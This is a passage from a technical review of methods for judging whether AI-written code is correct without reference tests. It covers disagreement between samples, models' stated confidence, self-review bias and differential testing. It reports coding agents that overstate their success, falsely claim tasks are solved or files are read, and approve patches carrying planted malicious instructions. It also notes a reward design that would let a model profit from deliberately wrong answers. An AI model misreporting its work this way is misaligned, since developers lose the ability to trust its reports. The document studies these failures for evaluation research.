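The eigenvalues measure how much of the table each independent pattern of behaviour accounts for. If programs in the same group always agree and programs in different groups never do, the eigenvalues are each group's share of the programs, and *U* equals the ordinary entropy *H*. For two programs that agree on 90% of inputs, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, so *U* is 0.20, whereas treating them as separate groups would give 0.69.

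### How much error disagreement implies

Valentin and colleagues use a simpler measure, for which they can prove a guarantee. *Incoherence* is the probability that two programs sampled from one model for one task give different outputs on a random input. The model's *error* on the task is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input. Incoherence is at most twice the error. To see why, let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the two sampled programs, *f*\* a correct program and *x* a random input:

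```
If f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x), then f₁(x) ≠ f*(x) or f₂(x) ≠ f*(x).

P(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)) ≤ P(f₁(x) ≠ f*(x) or f₂(x) ≠ f*(x))
                 ≤ P(f₁(x) ≠ f*(x)) + P(f₂(x) ≠ f*(x))

incoherence ≤ error + error = 2 × error
```

The first line holds because two correct outputs would be the same. The step to a sum uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of two events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Both programs come from the same model, so each has the same probability of being wrong. An incoherence of 0.10 therefore means the error is at least 0.05, and this can be established without knowing any correct answers.

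Suppose that one program in ten is wrong on 30% of inputs and the other nine are always right. The error is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. To find the incoherence, draw two programs at random, putting the first back before drawing the second. The chance that exactly one of them is the faulty program is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. Such a pair differs on 30% of inputs, so the incoherence is 0.054, just under the limit of 0.06. The next table shows what happens when more of the ten programs have the same fault and give the same wrong outputs:

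| Programs with the fault | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.03 | 0.054 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.27 | 0.054 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.30 | 0 |

Incoherence sets a minimum for the error but no maximum. It is the same when one of ten programs is faulty as when nine share a fault, although the error is nine times as large in the second case. When all ten share the fault, incoherence is zero and the error is at its highest.

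If incoherence were 1% or more, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no difference in 299 independent comparisons. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the programs nearly always agree, but they may agree on a wrong answer, and checking more pairs would not reveal that.

### Sixteen models on two benchmarks

Valentin and colleagues tested incoherence with 16 models on HumanEval and 426 tasks from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6, and the team compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. They measured error by comparing the programs with the benchmark's reference solution. Averaged over the models, incoherence was above zero for 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which the model made any error.

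When a model's ten programs for a task all agreed (zero incoherence), they were less likely to be wrong, but often still were. The mean error was 30% over all MBPP tasks and 19% on those with zero incoherence. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 11% and 5%.

Some of the MBPP error may come from the benchmark. The extended version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), reports an error of 30% on MBPP for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 27% for the much stronger Claude 4 Opus. On HumanEval, their errors were 16% and 6%. If the MBPP errors were ordinary bugs, the stronger model should have reduced them by more. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some task descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference solutions wrong. Their altered inputs may also include cases that the task's author never considered.

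Sampling more programs raised the share of errors detected. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Programs per task | MBPP tasks detected | HumanEval tasks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Generating a second program was enough to detect at least a third of the faulty tasks. Going from 10 programs to 50 raised the cost of covering MBPP from about $9 to $44 and detected a further 9% of the faulty tasks. Adding inputs cost less but helped less. Increasing them from 100 to 10,000 raised detection on MBPP from 68% to 74%.

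Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval. Some of this increase may come from new errors rather than better detection of the same ones. A higher temperature can make the model write new faulty programs, and a fault that appears in only one or two of the ten programs is easy to detect.

Comparing repeated attempts misses errors on which the attempts agree. In an example from Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder had to list the even digits between two integers. Its programs consistently listed even integers instead, including 10 and 12, which are not digits. The uncertainty score was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but none of the programs passed the tests. The example in the request ran from 2 to 8, which fit both readings. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many more programs in training for listing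 even integers than for listing even digits.

### When disagreement is a false alarm

Valentin and colleagues state that error detection based on incoherence "never produces false positives". This follows from the inequality, since a model with zero error on a task must have zero incoherence. But the statement is about the model's performance on the task, and a reviewer wants to know whether one particular program is correct. In the example with one faulty program in ten, incoherence correctly shows that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. A reviewer who picked one of the ten at random would get a correct program nine times out of ten, so the warning would usually be a false alarm.

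The proof also assumes that every input has exactly one right output, but many requests allow several. Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the most common word in a text. If two words are tied, one program may return whichever came first in the text and another whichever comes first in the alphabet. Both do what was asked, so their disagreement doesn't mean that either has a bug, though it does show that the request needs a rule for ties. Programs that use random numbers or the current time can also disagree without having a bug.

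He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ran into this problem with BigCodeBench, whose tasks often allow a range of valid outputs. Comparing exact outputs put acceptable programs in different groups, so the researchers grouped programs by which of the specification's conditions each one satisfied. The resulting scores had an AUROC of about 0.67. This method needs conditions that a program can check, so it requires part of the specification that is missing when there is no oracle.

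Slow programs can cause false alarms too. One HumanEval task asks how many *n*-digit numbers start or end with 1. A model wrote programs that counted correctly by checking every number, which takes too long when *n* is large. Code-MUE treats two programs that run out of time as disagreeing, because neither has produced an output to compare. These programs therefore received a high uncertainty score. Ren and colleagues defend this as a safe default, since code that takes too long is unreliable in practice.

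Sharma and David tried to distinguish answers that vary because the model lacks knowledge from answers that vary because several are valid. They adapted a method that shows the model one of its earlier answers and asks again. If the new answer depends heavily on the one shown, the method treats this as a sign that the model doesn't know. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on easy problems, the resulting score correlated with correctness at −0.22, much weaker than the −0.56 for entropy. They think this is because LiveCodeBench problems are unambiguous, so there was little harmless variation to remove. They left ambiguous requests, where the method would matter most, for future work.

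### Hard tasks or wrong programs?

On LiveCodeBench, functional entropy predicts errors better than any token score that Bouchard and colleagues tested. For each task, each of their five models wrote one program to be judged and ten more for comparison. Functional entropy had an AUROC of 0.829 to 0.859, while no token score reached 0.80. Using five comparison programs instead of ten usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. On the Java tasks, functional entropy scored 0.628 to 0.701 and had almost no advantage over minimum token negentropy. On 270 SQL tasks, functional entropy scored 0.674 to 0.840.

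As with token probabilities, these figures could largely reflect how difficult each task was for the model. Bouchard and colleagues judged only one program per task, so they did not compare correct and incorrect programs for the same task.

Their results suggest that task difficulty accounts for most of the signal. Functional entropy gives all eleven programs for a task the same score. They also tested the functional equivalence rate, which is the share of the other ten programs that behave like the one under review. If disagreement were good at identifying individual faulty programs, this second score should do clearly better. On LiveCodeBench, the two scores performed within about 0.01 of each other for every model, and on SQL, functional entropy did better for all five models.

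He and colleagues made a similar comparison with two scores that take account of how often programs differ. One score averages over all pairs of programs and had an AUROC of 0.794 to 0.827 on LiveCodeBench. The other measures how far the alternatives are from the program the user would see and had an AUROC of 0.808 to 0.844. Focusing on that program therefore added less than 0.02. One reason may be that the program usually belongs to the largest group, which would make the two scores similar.

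Code-MUE's main results are about tasks rather than individual programs. Ren and colleagues sampled 100 programs per task from eight models and counted a task as solved if at least one program passed the tests. Uncertainty separated solved tasks from unsolved ones with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.92 across four benchmarks. A low-uncertainty task could count as solved even if most of its programs were wrong.

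The same agreement table can be used within a task to choose the program that agrees most with the others. Ren and colleagues report that this choice was often correct more than 80% of the time, counting only tasks with at least one correct program. They don't compare it with a random choice on the same tasks, which could also do well, since a single HumanEval program from GPT-4.1-mini passes 94% of the time. Choosing by agreement helps when the correct programs form the largest group, but it will favour a faulty program when most of them share a fault.

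He and colleagues also report results that conflict with those of Bouchard and colleagues. On LiveCodeBench, they found an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69 for semantic entropy with a language model as judge. Two models appear in both studies. For GPT-4o-mini, He and colleagues report 0.607 and Bouchard and colleagues 0.859. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures are 0.639 and 0.857. The studies used different temperatures, 0.6 and 1.0, but this is unlikely to explain such a gap because He and colleagues' own scores changed much less with temperature. It is more likely that the judge formed the groups differently in the two studies.

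Their result for incoherence is harder to explain. For GPT-4o-mini, incoherence had an AUROC of 0.534, while their own score based on all pairs had 0.826. But if no program crashes, their score is exactly half the incoherence on the same inputs, and halving every score does not change the AUROC. The gap must therefore come from how each method handles crashes, chooses inputs or estimates the average, and not from measuring the distance between ordinary outputs, which is the advantage that He and colleagues emphasise.

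Their low scores for competing methods are therefore weak evidence that disagreement is a poor signal. Their own scores, around 0.8, are close to those for functional entropy.

Those scores depended partly on inputs that would be unavailable in practice. By default, He and colleagues generated inputs by altering the benchmark's own test cases. When they used only the function's interface and the wording of the request instead, the AUROC of their best score for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.752 to 0.711 on MBPP. Disagreement was still informative, but less so without existing test cases, which is when a substitute oracle is most needed.

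### Newer models and larger code

Disagreement can only reveal errors if repeated attempts differ, so the method would weaken if newer models wrote more uniform programs. The 16 models of Valentin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. The last two columns of this table show how much lower the error was when all ten programs agreed:

| Model | MBPP tasks detected | HumanEval tasks detected | HumanEval error, all tasks | HumanEval error, zero incoherence |
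|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 85% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 72% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

Agreement between programs was a strong sign of correct code for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but not for Claude 4 Opus, whose error was nearly the same whether or not its programs agreed. Age and strength alone don't explain the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar overall error to the Claude models but a much higher detection rate.

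One possible cause is post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-training can concentrate probability on fewer continuations, as instruction training did for OpenCoder, which would make repeated attempts more alike at the same temperature. Another possibility is that a strong model makes few random slips, so most of its remaining errors come from misreading a task the same way each time or from faulty reference solutions. Separating these explanations would require sampling programs from the same model before and after post-training, which none of the disagreement studies discussed here did.

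Results are better on harder tasks. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, the newest model in any of these experiments. It solved 83% of LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt, and their best uncertainty score still had an AUROC of 0.825. The weak results for the earlier Claude models may therefore partly reflect how easy HumanEval is for them. Testing the models of late 2026 would require tasks that they often fail.

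There is little evidence about code that spans many files. BigCodeBench, which He and colleagues call "repository-scale", asks for single functions that call outside libraries. Even on these tasks, their AUROC of 0.67 was well below their LiveCodeBench results. Ren and colleagues report one case from a real project, the Python library Requests. They had GPT-4.1-nano write a class 20 times and examined one of the class's methods. The uncertainty score was 0.09, and 18 of the 20 versions were correct.

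A single method with few errors cannot show whether disagreement would reveal a fault in a large change. Such a change may write to a database or alter several files. Comparing two versions means running each from the same starting state and deciding which differences matter. Ren and colleagues suggest checking functions or classes separately, as developers do with unit tests. This would keep the comparison manageable but miss faults that appear only when the parts work together.

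## Asking the model how sure it is

Repeated attempts are hard to compare when a change covers many files. A simpler method is to ask a model how likely the change is to be right. The model's answer, called its *stated confidence*, requires no test inputs or second version of the code.

### Three ways to ask

A developer can ask the model to rate how sure it is. Bouchard and colleagues have the model choose one of six levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and convert the choice to a number between 0 and 1. This method works with any model, open or closed.

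Another method is to give the model the task and the code, ask whether the code is correct, and record the probability it assigns to "True" as its next token. Kadavath and colleagues used this method in 2022, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). A plain yes-or-no answer might be "True" whether that probability is 0.55 or 0.99, so recording the probability preserves the difference. Unlike token confidence in the program itself, this score measures how likely the model rates the code to be correct, so an unusual variable name need not lower it.

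In a real project, whether a patch (a proposed change) is right often depends on files that the patch doesn't touch. A developer can therefore have a second agent explore the repository and read the patch before estimating the probability that it is right. This takes more computation than asking a single question, but the estimate can draw on much more information.

### Before, during and after the work

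Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this last method in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of issues from real software projects. On average, a solution changes 107 lines across about four files, and tests decide whether it succeeds. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the tasks as coding agents. Separate agents running the same model then estimated the chance of success. They could read the repository but could not change it or see test results.

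The estimates came at different stages. Before the work, the estimating agent had only the issue and the repository. During the work, it also had the steps taken so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the total. Afterwards, it had the finished patch. Some of these final reviews used a different prompt, which told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the results before and after the work, with 95% confidence intervals for the AUROC where the paper reports them:

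| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after, seeking bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after, seeking bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

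The mean estimates were all far too high. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or more, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. A team that accepted every patch rated at 70% or more would therefore have accepted most of the faulty ones.

The Brier scores are just as poor. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the ordinary review after the work scored 0.40, while predicting the 35% base rate for every patch would score 0.23. All nine combinations of model and method in the table scored worse than their base rate would.

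The numbers could still be useful if they ranked correct patches above incorrect ones, but there is little sign that they do. Only one of the seven intervals lies wholly above 0.5. The intervals are wide because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks, so a modest signal is still possible. For the ordinary reviews by GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude, the AUROCs are unlikely to exceed 0.70, which rules out a strong signal.

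Estimates made before any code was written ranked the outcomes slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch did for all three models, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulties. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name that the underlying browser engine uses for the setting. The reviewing agent read the finished patch, described its logic as sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

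An estimate made before the model writes the patch can only reflect how hard the task looks. The same is true of the probes that Di Cicco trained on hidden states at the end of the prompt. If such an estimate is as accurate as one made after reviewing the patch, the review probably adds little information about the patch itself.

Confidence usually fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT-5.2-Codex's dropped from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt succeeded. Claude's even fell slightly more in successful attempts, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

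Claude's average confidence was 64% before the work, 17% near the end and 61% once the patch was finished. The attempts succeeded 27% of the time. Confidence seems to depend mainly on what the estimating agent is shown, and unfinished work may look unlikely to succeed. A rule that stopped an agent or called in a person whenever confidence fell would have interrupted good attempts about as often as bad ones.

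### Does looking for bugs add information?

The bug-seeking prompt gave the best calibration for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across groups of similar estimates. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

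When most patches fail and most estimates are high, anything that lowers the estimates will improve calibration. Suppose a reviewer gives a good patch 80% and a bad one 75%. Taking 15 points off both brings the estimates closer to a low success rate but doesn't help anyone choose between the patches. The prompt adds information only if it lowers the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones.

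Kaddour and colleagues tested this by comparing the average drop for patches that passed with the drop for patches that failed:

| Model | Drop for passing patches | Drop for failing patches | *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount. Platt scaling, which *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also considers for models' code revisions, adjusted the estimates much better, cutting the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01. However, giving every patch an estimate of 35% would also have an ECE close to zero. Unlike the prompt, Platt scaling also needs patches with known outcomes.

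The prompt seems to have added information for Gemini and Claude, since their estimates fell further for the failing patches and the AUROC rose. But with *p*-values of 0.18 and 0.09, chance could explain the differences. There is no evidence that the prompt added information for the third model.

Better calibration can also come with worse ranking when estimates are combined. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the lower of its estimates from before and after the work gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher one gave a worse ECE of 0.44 but an AUROC of 0.68, the highest in the study.

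A bug-seeking review can also describe a specific bug for a developer to check, a benefit that these scores don't measure. One task was to make the online book catalogue Open Library return a missing identifier. The patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. An ordinary review rated the patch at 85%. The bug-seeking review rated it at 25% and explained that a later function, which assembles the response, would still leave the field out. The patch did fail. A developer can check a claim like this in minutes, but a rating alone doesn't show where to look. Bug-seeking reviews cost an average of $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

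Under the ordinary prompts, agreement between different companies' models was not a reliable sign that a prediction was correct. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those unanimous predictions were correct. With the bug-seeking prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

### Rating a patch in the same conversation

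Favouring their own work can't be the main reason models are overconfident, because they also overestimate other models' code. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks, and the estimates were too high in every pairing. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, at 91% against 72% for its own. These reviews took place in a fresh session, however, and developers often ask for a review in the same conversation in which the model wrote the code.

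Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that a model's rating of its own code depends on how the code is presented. They had models fix issues from SWE-bench, an older benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Pro, and rate the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale. In the baseline, a user presented the patch in a new conversation. In the other formats, either the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, or the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply and the user then asked for a rating.

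The baseline ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as an earlier reply and to 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply. The share of pairs ranked the wrong way round therefore rose from 1% to 11%. Ratings of incorrect patches rose more than ratings of correct ones, which is why the ranking got worse. (The paper's text attributes these figures to Claude Sonnet 4, while a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches, so it isn't clear which model they belong to.)

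Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. In a related experiment on insecure patches, the ratings were typically within half a point of each other whether the baseline prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The layout of the conversation had a much larger effect, in one setting making a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the repository. Having the model reason more or less before giving its rating did not consistently help.

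The effect largely disappeared when the model rated another model's code, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every format. A team that tests its reviewing prompt on stored patches from other models would therefore miss the problem. To avoid it, the team only has to paste the patch into a new conversation.

### Why one baseline is so much higher

An AUROC of 0.99 would make a model's rating an excellent substitute oracle. Kaddour and colleagues also used a fresh session, with newer models and full access to the repository, but got only 0.51 to 0.58 from ordinary reviews.

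Khullar and colleagues kept only SWE-bench issues that an older and weaker model, Llama-70B, had failed to solve, so that incorrect patches would be plausible. Even so, SWE-bench Pro tasks tend to need larger changes. The fixes for SWE-bench issues have also been public for years, so a model may recognise a correct patch from its training data.

How the patches were produced probably matters more. Khullar and colleagues gave the model the relevant code and had it write the patch in a single pass, without running anything. Some patches written this way are likely to fail for obvious reasons, such as being incomplete or calling a function that doesn't exist. Kaddour and colleagues' patches came from agents that had worked with tools for up to about 15 minutes. Such an agent can find and fix its obvious mistakes, which leaves the reviewer with wrong patches that look right.

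Further evidence comes from Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. Li gave models the issue and the patch, much as in Khullar and colleagues' baseline, and asked whether the patch solved the issue. The 250 issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench, but 35 versions of a coding agent had written the patches. These are the median error rates across the 35 versions:

| Reviewing model | Failed patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
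|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct patches accepted and the share of failed patches rejected. These medians correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.60 to 0.69, much closer to Kaddour and colleagues' results than to 0.99. The issues are of the same kind as those Khullar and colleagues used, which suggests that the difference comes from the patches.

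Li also found that reviewers accepted a larger share of failed patches from stronger agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent, and this share had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the agent's success rate after adjusting for the task. We would expect this pattern if stronger agents' failures are subtler. A reviewing model may therefore become less reliable when a team upgrades its coding agent, even if the reviewer stays the same.

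Khullar and colleagues varied only how the same kind of patch appeared in the conversation, so their comparison between formats holds whatever the baseline. How much the format matters for subtler failures is unknown.

### Training a model to state its confidence

All of these results come from models that nobody had specifically trained to give calibrated estimates. Training for reasoning usually rewards a correct answer and ignores how confident the model was, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence along with its answer, and add a penalty based on the Brier score:

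```
reward = c − (q − c)²

c = 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong
q = stated confidence, from 0 to 1

If p is the true chance of being right, then on average:
reward = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]
       = p² − (q − p)²
```

The last line shows that, for any given answer, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then *p*², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. If *p* is 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

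A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. An honest 50% guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model could gain by giving wrong answers on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts. Their method gave an ECE of 0.03, against 0.37 with ordinary training, and an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.50. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% against 63.0%. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered the ECE only to 0.34. The improvement in calibration carried over only in part to six other sets of questions, where the new training still helped but the ECE was 0.21.

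None of those tests involved code. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) applied this training and related methods to programming problems. With Damani and colleagues' reward, the ECE was 0.05 on HumanEval+, where the model solved 86% of the problems, but about 0.27 on two versions of LiveCodeBench, where it solved 40% or fewer. The reported AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.83 across training methods, and each method had its lowest value on HumanEval+. Another successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

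In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents by scoring their confidence at every step against whether the whole attempt eventually succeeded. The agents were small models in text-based environments, such as a simulated household, and none of their tasks involved coding. In the household environment, training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate, since the agent rarely succeeded and its average confidence fell sharply.

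Hathidara then separated two abilities that most studies of uncertainty in code combine: telling tasks the agent can do from tasks it can't, and telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In the first three steps, the AUROC for the first ability rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, depending on the version of the reward. The AUROC for the second was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards, with no reliable improvement, although a second environment, TextWorld, did show an early gain. On the whole, training taught the agent which tasks it would probably fail, but gave it little ability to recognise a failing attempt.

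This kind of training also needs an oracle, because the reward depends on knowing which answers were right. For code, developers would have to train the model on problems that have tests and hope that the calibration carries over to code without tests.

### Models of late 2026

Few measurements exist for newer models, and not all of them show overconfidence. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had coding agents rebuild programs from a compiled version and its documentation, then rate their own results from 0 to 100. Hidden tests supplied the true scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their ratings had little relation to how well each attempt had gone. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too high, sometimes in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50.

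Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points, but this may not reflect better self-knowledge. It averaged 96.8% on these tasks, so a habit of answering "about 85" would make it look underconfident, while the same habit would make a weaker model look overconfident. On one of the hardest programs, the source code of the PHP language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70, when their true scores were 7 and 14.5.

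Better instructions may improve a model's estimate of its own work more than longer reasoning does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their results on long, specialised tasks. The amount of reasoning had almost no effect on this error, but giving the agents more information about the task reduced it. A brief request gives a model little of that information.

Agents' reports can be very accurate when they have something to check against. *AutoformBench* (2026) had agents write mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. Their final reports of "solved" or "unsolved" matched independent grading in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and GPT-6 Astra's did in 339 of 341. All ten errors were false claims of success. An agent working in Lean can presumably run the proof checker before it reports, so it can check much of its work. Reports without such a check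 are far less reliable, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found for agents that claimed to have read every file in a review.

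## Differential testing and shared mistakes

Testers were comparing programs written for the same task long before anyone compared repeated samples from a language model. *Differential testing* means running two or more implementations on the same inputs and treating any difference in output as a sign of error. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital used it to test compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run. They generated random C programs, passed each one through several compilers and ran the results. Nobody knew what these programs should print, and working it out by hand would have been impractical. But all the compilers were supposed to follow the same standard, so a result that differed from the others pointed to a possible bug.

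The method needs no expected outputs, but it does need a comparable program and good inputs. Random characters seldom got past a compiler's first stage, so McKeeman's team defined seven levels of input quality, from random characters up to programs that resembled real ones. They also had to remove false alarms, because the C standard leaves some results open and two correct compilers can differ on them. When outputs differed, the system ran the test again with extra checks and discarded it if the test program broke the rules of the language. It then shortened the remaining tests, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, so a person could see what had gone wrong.

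### What a difference proves

The faulty list program from the first section compares each number only with its neighbour. This second program for the same task sorts the list first:

```
def has_close_pair_sorted(numbers, threshold):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    for i in range(len(ordered) - 1):
        if ordered[i + 1] - ordered[i] < threshold:
            return True
    return False
```

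Given 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 and a threshold of 0.3, the correct program puts 1.0 next to 1.1 and returns True, while the faulty program returns False. A tester can tell which is right by checking the three numbers by hand. With the same threshold, the two programs disagree on about one in 18 lists of three random numbers between 0 and 10, so a hundred such lists would expose the fault with more than 99% probability.

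If a task has only one right output for each input, a difference between programs' outputs proves that at least one program is wrong, but doesn't show which one. Most of the bugs that McKeeman's team found were in the compilers they used for comparison, not in Digital's own.

Agreement proves much less, because programs written separately can contain the same error, called a *shared mistake*. The task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than the threshold, so the comparison should use `<`. Suppose two programmers both sort the list but write `<=`. For the list 1.0, 1.5 and a threshold of 0.5, both programs return True when the right answer is False, and no input will make their results differ.

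For any one input, two programs can produce four combinations:

| First program | Second program | Outputs | Does the comparison warn of an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Same | No, and there is none |
| Right | Wrong | Different | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Different | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Same | No |

Only the last combination hides an error. In the list task, two wrong programs always fall into this row, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. A program that returns a number or text can be wrong in many ways, so two faulty programs are more likely to return different answers.

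Comparing programs sampled from one model is a form of differential testing. The model writes each program without seeing the others, but all of them come from the same probability distribution and can easily share a misreading. Incoherence therefore gives no upper bound on the error. The value of any comparison depends on how often the programs share errors, and the classic measurement of this used human programmers.

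### Twenty-seven students and one specification

In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several people or teams write the same program separately. The finished system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates proposed using the same idea for testing, by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed. This would remove the need for an oracle.

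Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It checked 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and produced 241 true-or-false results for each input.

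Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully tested 28th program. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from the 28th program's.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. To work out how many such coincident failures to expect if the programs failed independently, take each program's own failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

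```
P0 = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)            (no program fails)
P1 = the sum over i of pᵢ × P0 ÷ (1 − pᵢ)    (exactly one fails)

expected coincident failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − P0 − P1)
```

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the result as 127, about a tenth of the actual number. Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs.

The dependence is even clearer in some pairs of programs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If these failures had been independent, the two versions would have failed on the same input less than once on average. Instead, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 got wrong.

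Programmers who never communicate can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had worked out the mathematics in 1985. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input *x*. Then:

```
chance that one program fails   = average of θ(x)
chance that two programs fail   = average of θ(x)²
                                = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)
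```

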